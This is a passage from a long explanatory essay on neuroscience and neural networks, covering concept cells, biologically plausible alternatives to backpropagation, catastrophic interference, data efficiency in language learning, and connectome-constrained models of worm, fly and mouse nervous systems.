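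Other recordings show less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal and parietal cortex of monkeys, with more in the prefrontal cortex. Training may explain part of the difference. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) contrasts two extremes. Random mixing gives a high-dimensional code that separates every situation but generalises badly, whereas structured selectivity gives a low-dimensional code that generalises well but separates fewer situations. A 2023 preprint of the work reported that the code moved from the first towards the second as monkeys learned an exclusive-or rule.

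The same population of neurons can also do different jobs at different times. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, a 2025 study of recordings from three tasks, reports that prefrontal activity identifies the current task and that the processing of sensory information changes with it. The study also describes how mixed selectivity lets a population carry several variables with little interference between them.

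Large recordings from people give a similar picture, even in the region that contains the concept cells. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019) reports that 785 of 4,917 units in 25 patients responded to at least one of 100 pictures, and that the activity of whole populations carried information about categories. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) found that 721 hippocampal neurons in 24 patients coded five categories in a distributed way, with each neuron contributing only during brief periods. These results are compatible with concept cells, because if each neuron responds to a few particular animals, the category "animal" has to be a pattern over many neurons.

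### Silencing and driving the cells

A sparse distributed code and a local code can look almost the same in recordings. They differ in whether each neuron helps to represent more than one thing. The number of active neurons doesn't distinguish them, because a local code could devote a million identical neurons to Jennifer Aniston. A list of everything a neuron responds to would help, but nobody can compile one, and Bowers could still say that the neuron codes for only one item on the list.

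Interventions are a better test, but the obvious one, Lettvin's surgery, can't distinguish the two kinds of code. Suppose five million neurons out of a billion respond to Aniston, and the brain assigns neurons to things at random. Then only about 0.5% of the neurons that respond to the Eiffel Tower also respond to Aniston. Silencing all five million would remove the representation of Aniston and barely affect that of the Eiffel Tower, even though every neuron takes part in many representations. Silencing one neuron would probably have no noticeable effect under either kind of code.

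A more informative test would silence all the neurons that respond strongly to Aniston and weakly to Kudrow. If they code only for Aniston, the patient should have trouble with Aniston alone. If they help to code both, the patient should have some trouble with Kudrow too. A second test would stimulate a single neuron. If that neuron helps to code a hundred things, firing it alone should not bring any of them to mind, whereas firing a true grandmother cell might. Both tests need recordings first to choose the neurons, and neither is feasible in people at present.

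Researchers can run such tests on language models. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for "entity cells", single units tied to one person or thing. In the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a unit made the model lose facts about that entity in particular. Activating one unit was usually enough to bring the facts back, at least for questions the model could already answer. The cells still responded when the name was written differently, much as concept cells respond to both a face and a name. The effect was weaker and less consistent in most other model families.

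These models were not designed to use local codes but developed them through ordinary training, as Bowers's simulations did. So finding grandmother cells in a brain would refute the claim that its codes are distributed, but it would not show that the brain learns in some way other than by adjusting its connections.

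## Whether the cortex could learn as networks do

Almost everyone agrees that brains learn partly by changing the strengths of their synapses, but what determines each change is disputed. Today's most capable networks learn by backpropagation, which Crick considered a prime example of neural networks' lack of realism. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) argues that Crick's 1989 article led to a lasting but mistaken belief among scientists that backpropagation is incompatible with the biology of the brain.

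### Backpropagation for one hidden unit

The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. Hidden units have no target values, so backpropagation calculates each one's error from its effect on the outputs.

Suppose a hidden unit sends its activation to two output units through connections with weights of 0.5 and −1.0. The first output is 0.2 too low and the second is 0.1 too high, so the errors (target minus actual) are 0.2 and −0.1. Backpropagation then takes four steps.

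1. Multiply each output error by the weight on the connection to that output. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and −1.0 × −0.1 = 0.1.
2. Add the products, which gives 0.2.
3. Multiply the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function, meaning how much its activation changes when its input changes slightly. We take all slopes as 1, so the hidden unit's error is 0.2.
4. Change each weight into the hidden unit by learning rate × error × input, exactly as in the delta rule.

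Because the hidden unit's error is positive, the network would do better if the unit were more active. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one sender whose activation is 1, the incoming weight rises by 0.02, and so does the hidden unit's activation. The first output then rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.02, so the errors shrink to 0.19 and −0.08. In a deeper network, the same four steps use the hidden unit's error to calculate errors for the layer below. One backward sweep calculates an error for every unit, however many there are.

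The brain has a cruder alternative. Dopamine and other neuromodulators reach large groups of neurons at once and can signal that things went better or worse than expected. But if one hidden unit should be more active and its neighbour less active, both receive the same signal. A network can still learn from this signal by trying random changes and keeping those that help, though this becomes very slow when there are many weights. The neuroscientist Mark Harnett, quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, says that learning this way "works, but it's inefficient".

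### What a brain would need

Step 1 uses the weights 0.5 and −1.0 to carry errors backwards, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction, so the brain would need separate return connections with the same strengths. *Learning in the Machine* (2016) calls this perhaps the most formidable obstacle, and notes that the strengths have to match throughout learning, not just in early development. Whenever a forward synapse changed, a return synapse on a different neuron would have to change by the same amount.

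A brain would also need signed errors for individual neurons. The second output error is −0.1, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Neurons also fire to send ordinary signals, so the error has to reach a neuron without mixing with its normal input.

Finally, a computer trains a network in separate phases. It runs the network forward, stores the activations, sends the errors back and only then changes the weights. A brain keeps receiving new input, so its neurons may already be responding to something else by the time an error returns.

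### Return connections that don't match

The simplest solution to the matching problem is to leave the weights unmatched. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014) introduced a method now known as feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. If the return weights in our example are 0.3 and −0.4, the hidden unit receives 0.3 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−0.1) = 0.10. That is half the correct error but has the right sign, so the unit learns in the right direction. With return weights of −0.3 and 0.4, it would receive −0.10 and learn in the wrong direction.

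Feedback alignment works even from poor starting weights, because the forward weights gradually come to agree with the return weights. For example, a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output might start with both forward weights at zero and a return weight of −0.4. The input is 1, the output error is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and activations can be negative. On the first trial the hidden unit receives an error of −0.4, so its incoming weight becomes −0.04. On the second trial its activation is −0.04, so the delta rule changes the outgoing weight by 0.1 × 1 × −0.04 = −0.004, giving it the same sign as the return weight. If the output error had been −1, the incoming weight would have become 0.04 and the outgoing weight would still have become −0.004.

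The 2014 paper reported that feedback alignment was as fast and accurate as backpropagation, but this has not held up on harder problems. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment and some related methods did much worse than backpropagation at recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Other researchers have proposed ways for the return connections to learn to match the forward ones. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a method that uses small random variations in the timing of spikes. If the connection from neuron A to neuron B is stronger than the one from B to A, A will make B fire more often than B makes A fire. Each synapse can detect this imbalance from the spikes that reach it and adjust until the imbalance disappears. In image recognition, networks using this method did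 much better than networks that could not correct such mismatches, though backpropagation remained the most accurate.

A group at MIT asked whether the whole learning circuit could assemble itself. Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, reports that randomly connected units with simple rules for changing their connections organised themselves into a network that learns from data. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2024) describes such a circuit, in which random connections between an upward and a downward pathway develop into a system that sends back errors. It cautions that this is not a complete real-time biophysical model.

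*Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio, 2025) simulates networks in which activity and weights change continuously, with no separate phases. The networks learned as long as the error arrived while its input was still present. If each image lasts 100 milliseconds and its error arrives 40 milliseconds late, the two overlap for 60 milliseconds, and the useful part of the weight change is about 60% of what it would be without the delay. With a delay of 100 milliseconds there is no overlap, and in the simulations accuracy at recognising digits fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing. Networks that pass errors back layer by layer tolerate delays less well, because each layer adds its own delay.

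### Where the error could be

These methods still have to put the error somewhere. There are three main proposals.

In predictive coding, each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. Separate error neurons in the lower area compare the prediction with the actual activity and send the difference up. The higher area changes its activity to reduce the errors. The synapses then change in proportion to the remaining error and the activity of the sending neuron, both of which are available locally. Because firing rates can't be negative, one population of neurons could signal "more than predicted" and another "less than predicted". O'Reilly objects that neurons in the cortex are too densely interconnected to keep predictions, outcomes and errors in separate channels. Another objection is that only errors travel upwards in the standard version, whereas higher areas clearly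 represent what is actually there.

**Dendrites.** Pyramidal neurons in the cortex receive most signals from the senses and lower areas near the cell body, and most signals from higher areas on the far branches of a long dendrite. A neuron could therefore receive its ordinary input and its error at the same time, in separate places. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* built a network on this idea. It also notes that strong input to the far branches can cause a long-lasting rise in voltage (a plateau potential), which can guide changes in the neuron's synapses. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, the error is the excitation from higher areas minus the inhibition from nearby neurons. With inhibition at 0.6, excitation of 0.8 gives an error of 0.2, and excitation of 0.5 gives an error of −0.1.

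**Changes over time.** In O'Reilly's theory, no neuron carries a separate error signal. The network settles on a prediction, the actual outcome arrives, and each neuron's error is the difference between its activity before and after the outcome. In our example, the outcome pushes the first output up by 0.2 and the second down by 0.1. If the connections run both ways with strengths of 0.5 and −1.0, the hidden unit's activity rises by 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1.0) × (−0.1) = 0.2, which is exactly the error that backpropagation calculates. Negative errors can be represented too, because activity can fall as well as rise. But the result is exact only if the return connections match the forward ones. With the random return weights above, the activity would rise by only 0.10.

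O'Reilly thinks that the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected to many areas of cortex, alternates between the prediction and the outcome. Many weak inputs from higher areas create the prediction. A few very strong inputs come from neurons in lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and briefly replace the prediction with the outcome. A full cycle would take about 200 milliseconds, so the cortex could learn from about five predictions a second.

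### Mice that control their own neurons

To find out whether neurons receive individual error signals, an experimenter has to know which neurons should become more active, and for ordinary skills nobody knows this. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by deciding for themselves which neurons should become more active. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

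The researchers chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each mouse and divided them at random into two groups of four or five. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. Six mice learned the task over two weeks, mainly by reducing the activity of the neurons that turned the pattern away.

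The researchers measured calcium signals, which reflect a neuron's activity, at two points on its long dendrite, one near the cell body and one further out. They then calculated whether the outer signal was larger or smaller than expected from the inner one. In neurons that turned the pattern towards the target, the outer signal was relatively large while the mouse was getting closer and relatively small while it was getting further away. In the other group the relationship was reversed. All six mice showed this, and it held when the analysis included only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. A signal broadcast to every neuron would have had the same sign in both groups.

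In another group of mice, the researchers used light to activate neurons that inhibit the outer dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and learning was impaired. The researchers had recalibrated the task with the light on, so the impairment was not simply a result of the neurons becoming quieter.

This is the best evidence so far that neurons in the cortex receive individually tailored signals. It is less certain that these signals instruct the synapses. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that they might be part of the moment-to-moment computation instead. The light was also on throughout the task, so it could have interfered with performance as well as learning. The signals were weak, too. A decoder using them correctly predicted whether a trial would succeed only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

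The results don't point clearly to backpropagation either. The dendrites tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. The data also fit target propagation, in which higher areas send each neuron a target for its activity rather than an error. The researchers recorded from only one area, so they could not tell whether errors pass from layer to layer. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Credit Assignment During Learning* describes a project that comes closer to observing the synapses by tracking how each neuron's influence on its neighbours changes as mice learn similar tasks.

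### Synapses that respond to a change in firing

O'Reilly's theory makes a more specific prediction. A synapse should strengthen when activity on both sides of it rises between prediction and outcome, weaken when activity falls, and stay the same when activity is steady. The rule is

change in weight = (sender × receiver in the second phase) − (sender × receiver in the first phase)

Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested this idea in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second while injecting a low or high current into the neuron. Each level lasted 100 milliseconds, and they repeated the 200-millisecond pattern ten times.

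The table compares the results with two rules, coding low activity as 1 and high activity as 2. The simple Hebbian rule adds up the products of sender and receiver activity over both halves, so more activity always means more strengthening.

| Activity in the two halves | Simple Hebbian rule | O'Reilly's rule | Strength after 30 to 35 minutes (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 5 | +3 | 142 |
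| 50, then 25 | 5 | −3 | 73 |
| 25 throughout | 2 | 0 | 112 |
| 50 throughout | 8 | 0 | 109 |

The two steady conditions were about one standard error above 100, so Jang and colleagues count them as no change. The simple Hebbian rule fails badly because it predicts the most strengthening for constant high activity and can't explain why the same activity in a different order has the opposite effect.

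The experiment shows how these synapses respond to a pattern that the experimenters imposed, but not that such changes carry errors in a living brain. A Hebbian rule that compared current activity with a threshold set by activity in the previous tenth of a second would give the same results without involving errors. The tissue came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, although O'Reilly's theory is mainly about the cortex. The activity of the sending and receiving neurons also always changed together, so we don't know what happens when only one changes.

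### Whether only one theory fits

O'Reilly, a co-author of that experiment, argues that only this theory meets three requirements, which follow Marr's levels. The learning method must be powerful enough for human intelligence, known circuits must be able to carry it out, and its chemical mechanism must be explained. O'Reilly calls this conclusion "deliberately provocative". Because O'Reilly is also the theory's main proponent, each part of the argument needs checking.

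O'Reilly argues persuasively that pure Hebbian learning isn't powerful enough. It finds things that tend to occur together, but it doesn't coordinate changes in different layers to serve a common goal. Backpropagation does, and no other method has trained networks as capable as today's language models. However, those models use exact backpropagation, while O'Reilly's theory only approximates it, so their success supports other approximations equally well. Backpropagation may also have benefited from the available hardware. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, agree that the largest networks still depend on backpropagation or close relatives of it, but point out that current chips favour large batches of dense calculations and handle sparse, local updates poorly.

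There are serious rival theories of the circuits involved. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment*, propose that feedback from higher areas reaches the dendrites and changes synapses through bursts of firing. They say their theory accounts for neuron-specific error signals in dendrites, like those Francioni and colleagues reported. O'Reilly's theory doesn't need such signals. In his theory, learning through the outer dendrites instead rapidly tunes the neurons that send the cortex's output.

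The chemical account is incomplete by O'Reilly's own standard. It relies on a competition between two enzymes, one that strengthens synapses and one that weakens them. If the strengthening enzyme responds faster, the synapse in effect compares recent activity with slightly earlier activity. But the difference in speed is a prediction, and Jang and colleagues say the molecular basis of their result is still unknown.

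One way to investigate how the cortex learns might be to train identical networks with different rules and see which comes to resemble the brain most. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared human brain scans with networks trained by four rules, including backpropagation, feedback alignment and predictive coding. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, an untrained network with random weights matched the scans slightly better than one trained by backpropagation, at least when the test images were large. In an area that responds to the shapes of objects, networks trained by three of the rules matched the scans better than the untrained network did, but no better than one another. In the inferior temporal cortex, the scans were too noisy to distinguish any of the networks. Comparing networks with scans of adult brains in this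 way therefore gives little evidence about how those brains learned.

### New lessons that erase old ones

Even if the cortex could carry out backpropagation, it would also face the problem of learning from experiences in the order they occur, whereas engineers usually shuffle a network's training examples.

Suppose an output unit has two inputs. Item A turns on both inputs and should produce 1, while item B turns on only the first and should produce 0. If we start with zero weights and train on A alone, both weights rise to 0.5. If we then train on B alone, the first weight falls to 0, and the output for A drops to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 give the correct output for both items, and the network approaches them if we keep alternating between A and B.

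In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severely a network can forget old material when it learns something new. They trained a network on 17 sums involving the number 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums involving 2. After one round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones. They called this catastrophic interference. People also forget, but less drastically. In a 1959 experiment, people who learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues could still recall about half of the first. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it forgot the first list almost completely.

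In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the problem by having two memory systems. They illustrated it with a network that had learned about several animals and was then trained on the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. The network learned quickly when trained on penguins alone, but this damaged what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins with the other animals did little damage, though learning was much slower. They suggested that the hippocampus, with its sparse patterns, first stores new events and later replays them to the cortex, which can then mix them with old ones and learn slowly.

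This theory explains why people with damage to the hippocampus often lose recent memories but keep older ones, since the cortex has had time to learn the older ones. It also fits the finding that groups of hippocampal neurons that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again during sleep. A 2007 study was harder to reconcile with the theory. Rats that had already learned where to find several flavours of food could learn two new locations in one trial, and within two days they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. McClelland replied in 2013 with simulations in which a network also learned quickly, and without much interference, when new facts were consistent with what it already knew. So the cortex may learn slowly only when new information conflicts with old.

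The two-system theory doesn't help decide between learning rules, because any system that stores knowledge in shared connections would benefit from mixing old examples with new ones, whether or not it uses backpropagation.

Some learning is too fast for either kind of gradual training. Quanta Magazine describes a form of plasticity in the hippocampus that works over several seconds and could allow learning from a single experience. A plateau potential in a neuron's dendrites changes synapses active seconds before or after it, so an outcome can still affect the connections that led up to it. O'Reilly sees this as supplementing slow, error-driven learning by quickly finding new uses for knowledge the cortex built up gradually.

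### How much experience, and in what order

Language models need at least ten thousand times as many words as a person, which is another reason to doubt that brains learn as networks do. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that counting words is misleading because children also see. He estimates that a four-year-old's optic nerves have carried about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But much of that data is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak well, so vision can't fully explain how little language children need.

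Researchers have also tried training networks on less text. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues organised the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams trained language models on at most 100 million words. The tests included choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The winning models outperformed some models that had trained on trillions of words. Their results show that much of the grammar these tests cover can be learned without trillions of words, although the models did not learn to hold a conversation, which four-year-olds can do.

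In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It learned to link words with things but not to talk, so this is evidence about only one part of learning a language.

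The remaining gap between how much data networks and children need is not direct evidence against backpropagation in the brain. A network usually starts from random weights, whereas a baby's brain already has structure that evolved. Children also choose what to look at and get answers from the people around them. Any of these differences could reduce the data a child needs without requiring a different learning rule.

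The order of experience can matter as well as the amount. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) reports a study in which networks had to respond only when two stimuli lasted for different lengths of time. Mice did a similar task with smells. Both did better at the complex task if they first learned a simpler one, and both made predictable errors after poorly structured training. The networks also developed patterns of activity similar to those in a part of the mouse brain important for learning.

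In the BabyLM Challenge, by contrast, many teams tried ordering the text from simple to complex, and most saw little benefit. This may be because the mice's simple task was designed as a step towards the complex one, while short, easy sentences may not prepare a network for long ones in the same way.

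## Whether the pattern of connections carries the computation

Connectionists hold that what an animal has learned is stored in the connections among its neurons, whatever rule the brain uses to change them. If that is literally true, a connectome, which is a map of those connections, should explain much of what the animal's nervous system does. Researchers now have connectomes for a few small animals and can test the idea.

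### Forty years with the worm's wiring

In 1986, the year *Parallel Distributed Processing* appeared, John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The diagram did not let anyone calculate how the worm would behave, partly because it was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* mentions a major gap in the nerve cord, which researchers had filled by assuming that a few neurons were typical of the rest.

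A complete diagram would not have been enough either. Electron microscope images show where two neurons meet, but they don't directly show whether the synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Units with the same connection diagram can therefore respond differently to the same inputs. Suppose a unit receives connections of strength 1 from units A and B. If its threshold is 0.5, it turns on when either A or B is on. If its threshold is 1.5, it turns on only when both are on. If the threshold is 0.5 and B's connection is inhibitory, it turns on only when A is on and B is off.

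Neurons also affect one another through chemicals that drift beyond the synapse, and wiring diagrams don't include these signals. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons while recording activity across the worm's head, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, and experiments on mutant worms showed that signals outside synapses were part of the reason.

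### Wiring plus a task

Researchers can use training to fill in the missing information. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with 45,669 units and about 1.5 million connections, copied from 64 types of neuron in the fruit fly's motion pathways. The connectome determined which units were connected and by how many synapses, and data on neurotransmitters and receptors determined whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and the strength of a single synapse between two types. The researchers set these numbers by using backpropagation to train the network to estimate motion in video clips, without any recordings from neurons.

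They trained 50 versions and compared the activity of each type of neuron with results from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Taking the median across versions, the network got this preference right for all 32 types whose preference was known. It also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges, that T5 neurons detect moving dark edges, and that their main input neurons don't detect motion.

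A control network with the right wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns still predicted well whether cells prefer bright or dark, but it predicted poorly which direction of motion they prefer. Another control, which was trained but had only a rough diagram of which cell types connect to which, predicted neural activity poorly. So in this circuit the wiring constrains the cells' responses a lot, but the network also has to be trained on a task to get the motion detectors right.

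Even together, the connections and the task don't fully determine how the network's neurons respond. One type of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in real flies. In some versions of the network it did too, in others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it didn't respond to direction at all. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group did only slightly better than the others. However, selecting the versions that got this type right also selected those that got two of its input types right.

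Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings it takes to remove this kind of ambiguity. They used one network as a stand-in for the brain. They gave a second network the same connections, but not the properties of the individual units, such as their thresholds. They then trained the second network to match the activity of a few units in the first, and it also matched the rest well above chance. It failed to match the rest when it was not given the connections.

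The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the number of units. Roughly, if a thousand neurons follow different mixtures of three underlying signals, a handful of recordings may be enough to work out the signals, and the wiring then helps determine each neuron's mixture. This is encouraging for large brains if their activity is simple in this sense. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar got these results on several networks, including two based on fly connectomes, but all of the networks were simulations whose wiring they knew perfectly.

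The same behaviour can also depend on different neurons in different versions of a network. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, silenced the output of the T4 and T5 neurons in all 50 of Lappalainen and colleagues' trained versions. Forty then passed at most two of eight motion tests, while the other ten passed more. Dhawan also found that ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task sometimes respond as if motion were reversed in an illusion that fools flies, as the fly network does. Reproducing the illusion is therefore not evidence for the fly's wiring in particular.

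### A whole fly brain without training

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried to get further with the wiring alone by simulating about 127,400 neurons with identical properties. Each simulated neuron adds up its input, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage passes a threshold. Predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases determined whether its connections were excitatory or inhibitory. The model had one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron.

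When the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100. They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the simulation and in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, 4 also did. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, so getting 10 of 11 right is much more impressive than the overall accuracy.

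The grooming circuit better illustrates why the whole diagram matters. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The simulation predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, an effect that can't be predicted from the direct connections alone.

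Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding the screen of 106 neuron types. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the simulation missed a real neuron that appears to start feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Another neuron it got wrong seems to use a neuropeptide, a slower chemical signal that the model leaves out.

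In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues put a similar network, with 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord, inside a simulated fly body. They left Shiu and colleagues' settings unchanged. Twenty simulated flies walked through nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls, and reached an average of 95% of them. After the researchers rewired the network, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the flies reached 18%.

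The network supplies only a single number, which represents how attractive the odour is. Two handwritten rules link the network to the body, and one of them works out which way to turn from the difference in odour between left and right. When the researchers fixed the attractiveness number near its normal value, flies that had lost their mushroom body (the brain region that handles learning about odours) again reached every source in an arena where they had reached none without this change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the measured wiring makes an odour attractive, but weak evidence that the wiring can navigate.

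### When shuffled wiring is an unfair opponent

Comparisons like these also depend on how the model's unknown settings are chosen. Shiu and colleagues set the strength of a synapse so that sugar would drive the motor neuron in the real wiring, then used the same strength in the shuffled networks. In Minnick and colleagues' rewired flies, the mushroom body was almost silent, and a different setting might have changed that. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) measured how much such choices matter by comparing real and altered wiring under three procedures. In the first, the unknown settings are chosen so that the real wiring works. In the second, each wiring gets its own best settings, and the third does the same within limits suggested by independent measurements.

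The table shows the results for two features of a simulated mushroom body that learned whether sixty odours were good or bad. Each figure is the accuracy with the real wiring minus the accuracy with the altered wiring.

| Feature of the real wiring | Settings chosen for the real wiring | Best settings for each | Best settings within measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
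| Which output neurons each mushroom-body cell connects to | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The first feature helps under every procedure, but the second stops helping when one subtype of cell is as active as imaging suggests it should be. At that level of activity, the model with the real wiring learned adequately under only 1 of 120 settings. Liu sensibly concludes that the model is missing something, rather than that the fly's wiring is poor.

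Liu's most worrying test used Lappalainen and colleagues' network. Rotating the whole wiring pattern by 180 degrees gives a network that can do nearly as well as the original, because it only has to interpret a rotated picture. But when the rotated network kept the settings trained for the original, it did worse than a network with scrambled fine wiring in all 50 versions. A test that ranks a nearly equivalent wiring below a scrambled one is weak evidence about which wiring is better.

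*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) found a similar bias in learning speed. Networks with the fly's wiring seemed to learn faster than randomly wired networks when both started from settings trained on the fly's wiring. The advantage disappeared when both started from the same random settings, though Dhiman followed training for only ten steps.

Some claims about wiring still hold up. Flies keep track of their heading with a ring of neurons, in which a bump of activity marks the current direction. In Liu's simulations of darkness, the real wiring kept the bump going in 42% of 400 settings, and completely rewired circuits never did. A circuit that holds a position on a ring needs connections arranged like a ring, so we'd most expect the pattern of connections to carry the computation here.

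### Mouse and monkey cortex

There is no complete map of the cortex's synapses, but there is a very large sample from the mouse. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of neurons in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, then imaged the same tissue to trace its connections. In 2025, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used these data to show that excitatory neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. This was true within and between layers and across visual areas. After they took into account which neurons were close enough to touch, similarity in what neurons respond to still predicted their connections, but similarity in where in the visual field they respond did not.

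Ding and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on a simple classification task and found that they developed the same preference. Removing connections between similar units did more damage than removing random ones. This supports the connectionists, since the preference arose from training alone. But it is only a statistical tendency, far from enough to infer a neuron's function from its connections. It also doesn't show whether the connections or the similar responses came first, since Hebb's rule would connect neurons because they already respond alike.

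Models of the monkey cortex use a much coarser map. Their units are whole areas or populations of neurons, and their connections come from tracers that show how strongly one area projects to another. Some of their predictions have held up. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Wang (2026) reports that one such model predicted longer-lasting activity in higher areas than in early sensory ones, and that recordings from single neurons in monkeys and mice support this. Monkeys sometimes report a faint stimulus when there was none. Averaged over trials, prefrontal activity seems to build up gradually before such a mistake. The model also predicts that this activity jumps suddenly, at a different moment in each trial, and that the gradual rise appears only in the average.

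*Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 30 macaque brain areas that can hold an item in working memory without being trained on a task. Jorge Mejias and colleagues developed the model, which holds the item through activity that sustains itself across several areas. They also built in differences in excitability between areas, so the memory doesn't come from the connections alone. Senden and colleagues acknowledge that most whole-brain models perform no task, and that networks built on the wiring between areas still need suitable weights before they can do anything useful.

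### Gallistel's challenge

All of these studies assume that the wiring diagram leaves out properties of neurons but not memories. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel rejects this assumption, arguing that animals remember quantities, such as how far they have walked or how long food takes to arrive, and must be able to retrieve them for later calculations, as a computer reads a number from its memory. A synaptic strength is a poor way to store these quantities because different experiences can produce the same strength. With the delta rule and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a weight that starts at zero reaches 0.19 after two pairings with a reward of 1, but also after one pairing with a reward of 1.9. Gallistel therefore thinks that memories are stored inside neurons, probably in molecules such as RNA.

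Connectionists can answer that a network could store the size of the reward in some connections and the number of pairings in others. Gallistel's argument is therefore strongest against storage in single synapses, and networks usually spread what they store across many.

The best evidence for Gallistel's side comes from Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. If a puff of air to the eye always follows a tone after a fixed delay, an animal learns to blink just in time, and its Purkinje cells learn to pause their firing at about the right moment. The usual explanation is that the tone activates different input fibres at different moments, and the cell changes only the synapses active at the right moment. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues ruled this out in ferrets by stimulating the input fibres directly with a steady train of pulses that carried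 no timing information. The cells still learned to pause after the trained delay of a few tenths of a second. The timing stayed the same when the stimulus lasted longer or shorter than in training, and drugs that blocked nearby inhibitory neurons did not abolish it.

This delayed pause is hard to explain with units that just add up weighted inputs, because a single weight can make a unit pause but cannot make it wait 200 milliseconds first. The result shows that the timing mechanism is inside the cell, but not that the cell stores the interval in RNA or away from its synapses. A synapse includes part of the receiving cell, and the number or state of the receptors there could set the delay. In 2015 Johansson and colleagues found that blocking one type of receptor, mGluR7, removed the learned pause. That is consistent with storage near the synapse, although the receptor might only give access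 to a memory kept deeper in the cell. A connectionist could accommodate either version by letting units learn delays as well as weights, but the weights would then no longer hold all the knowledge.

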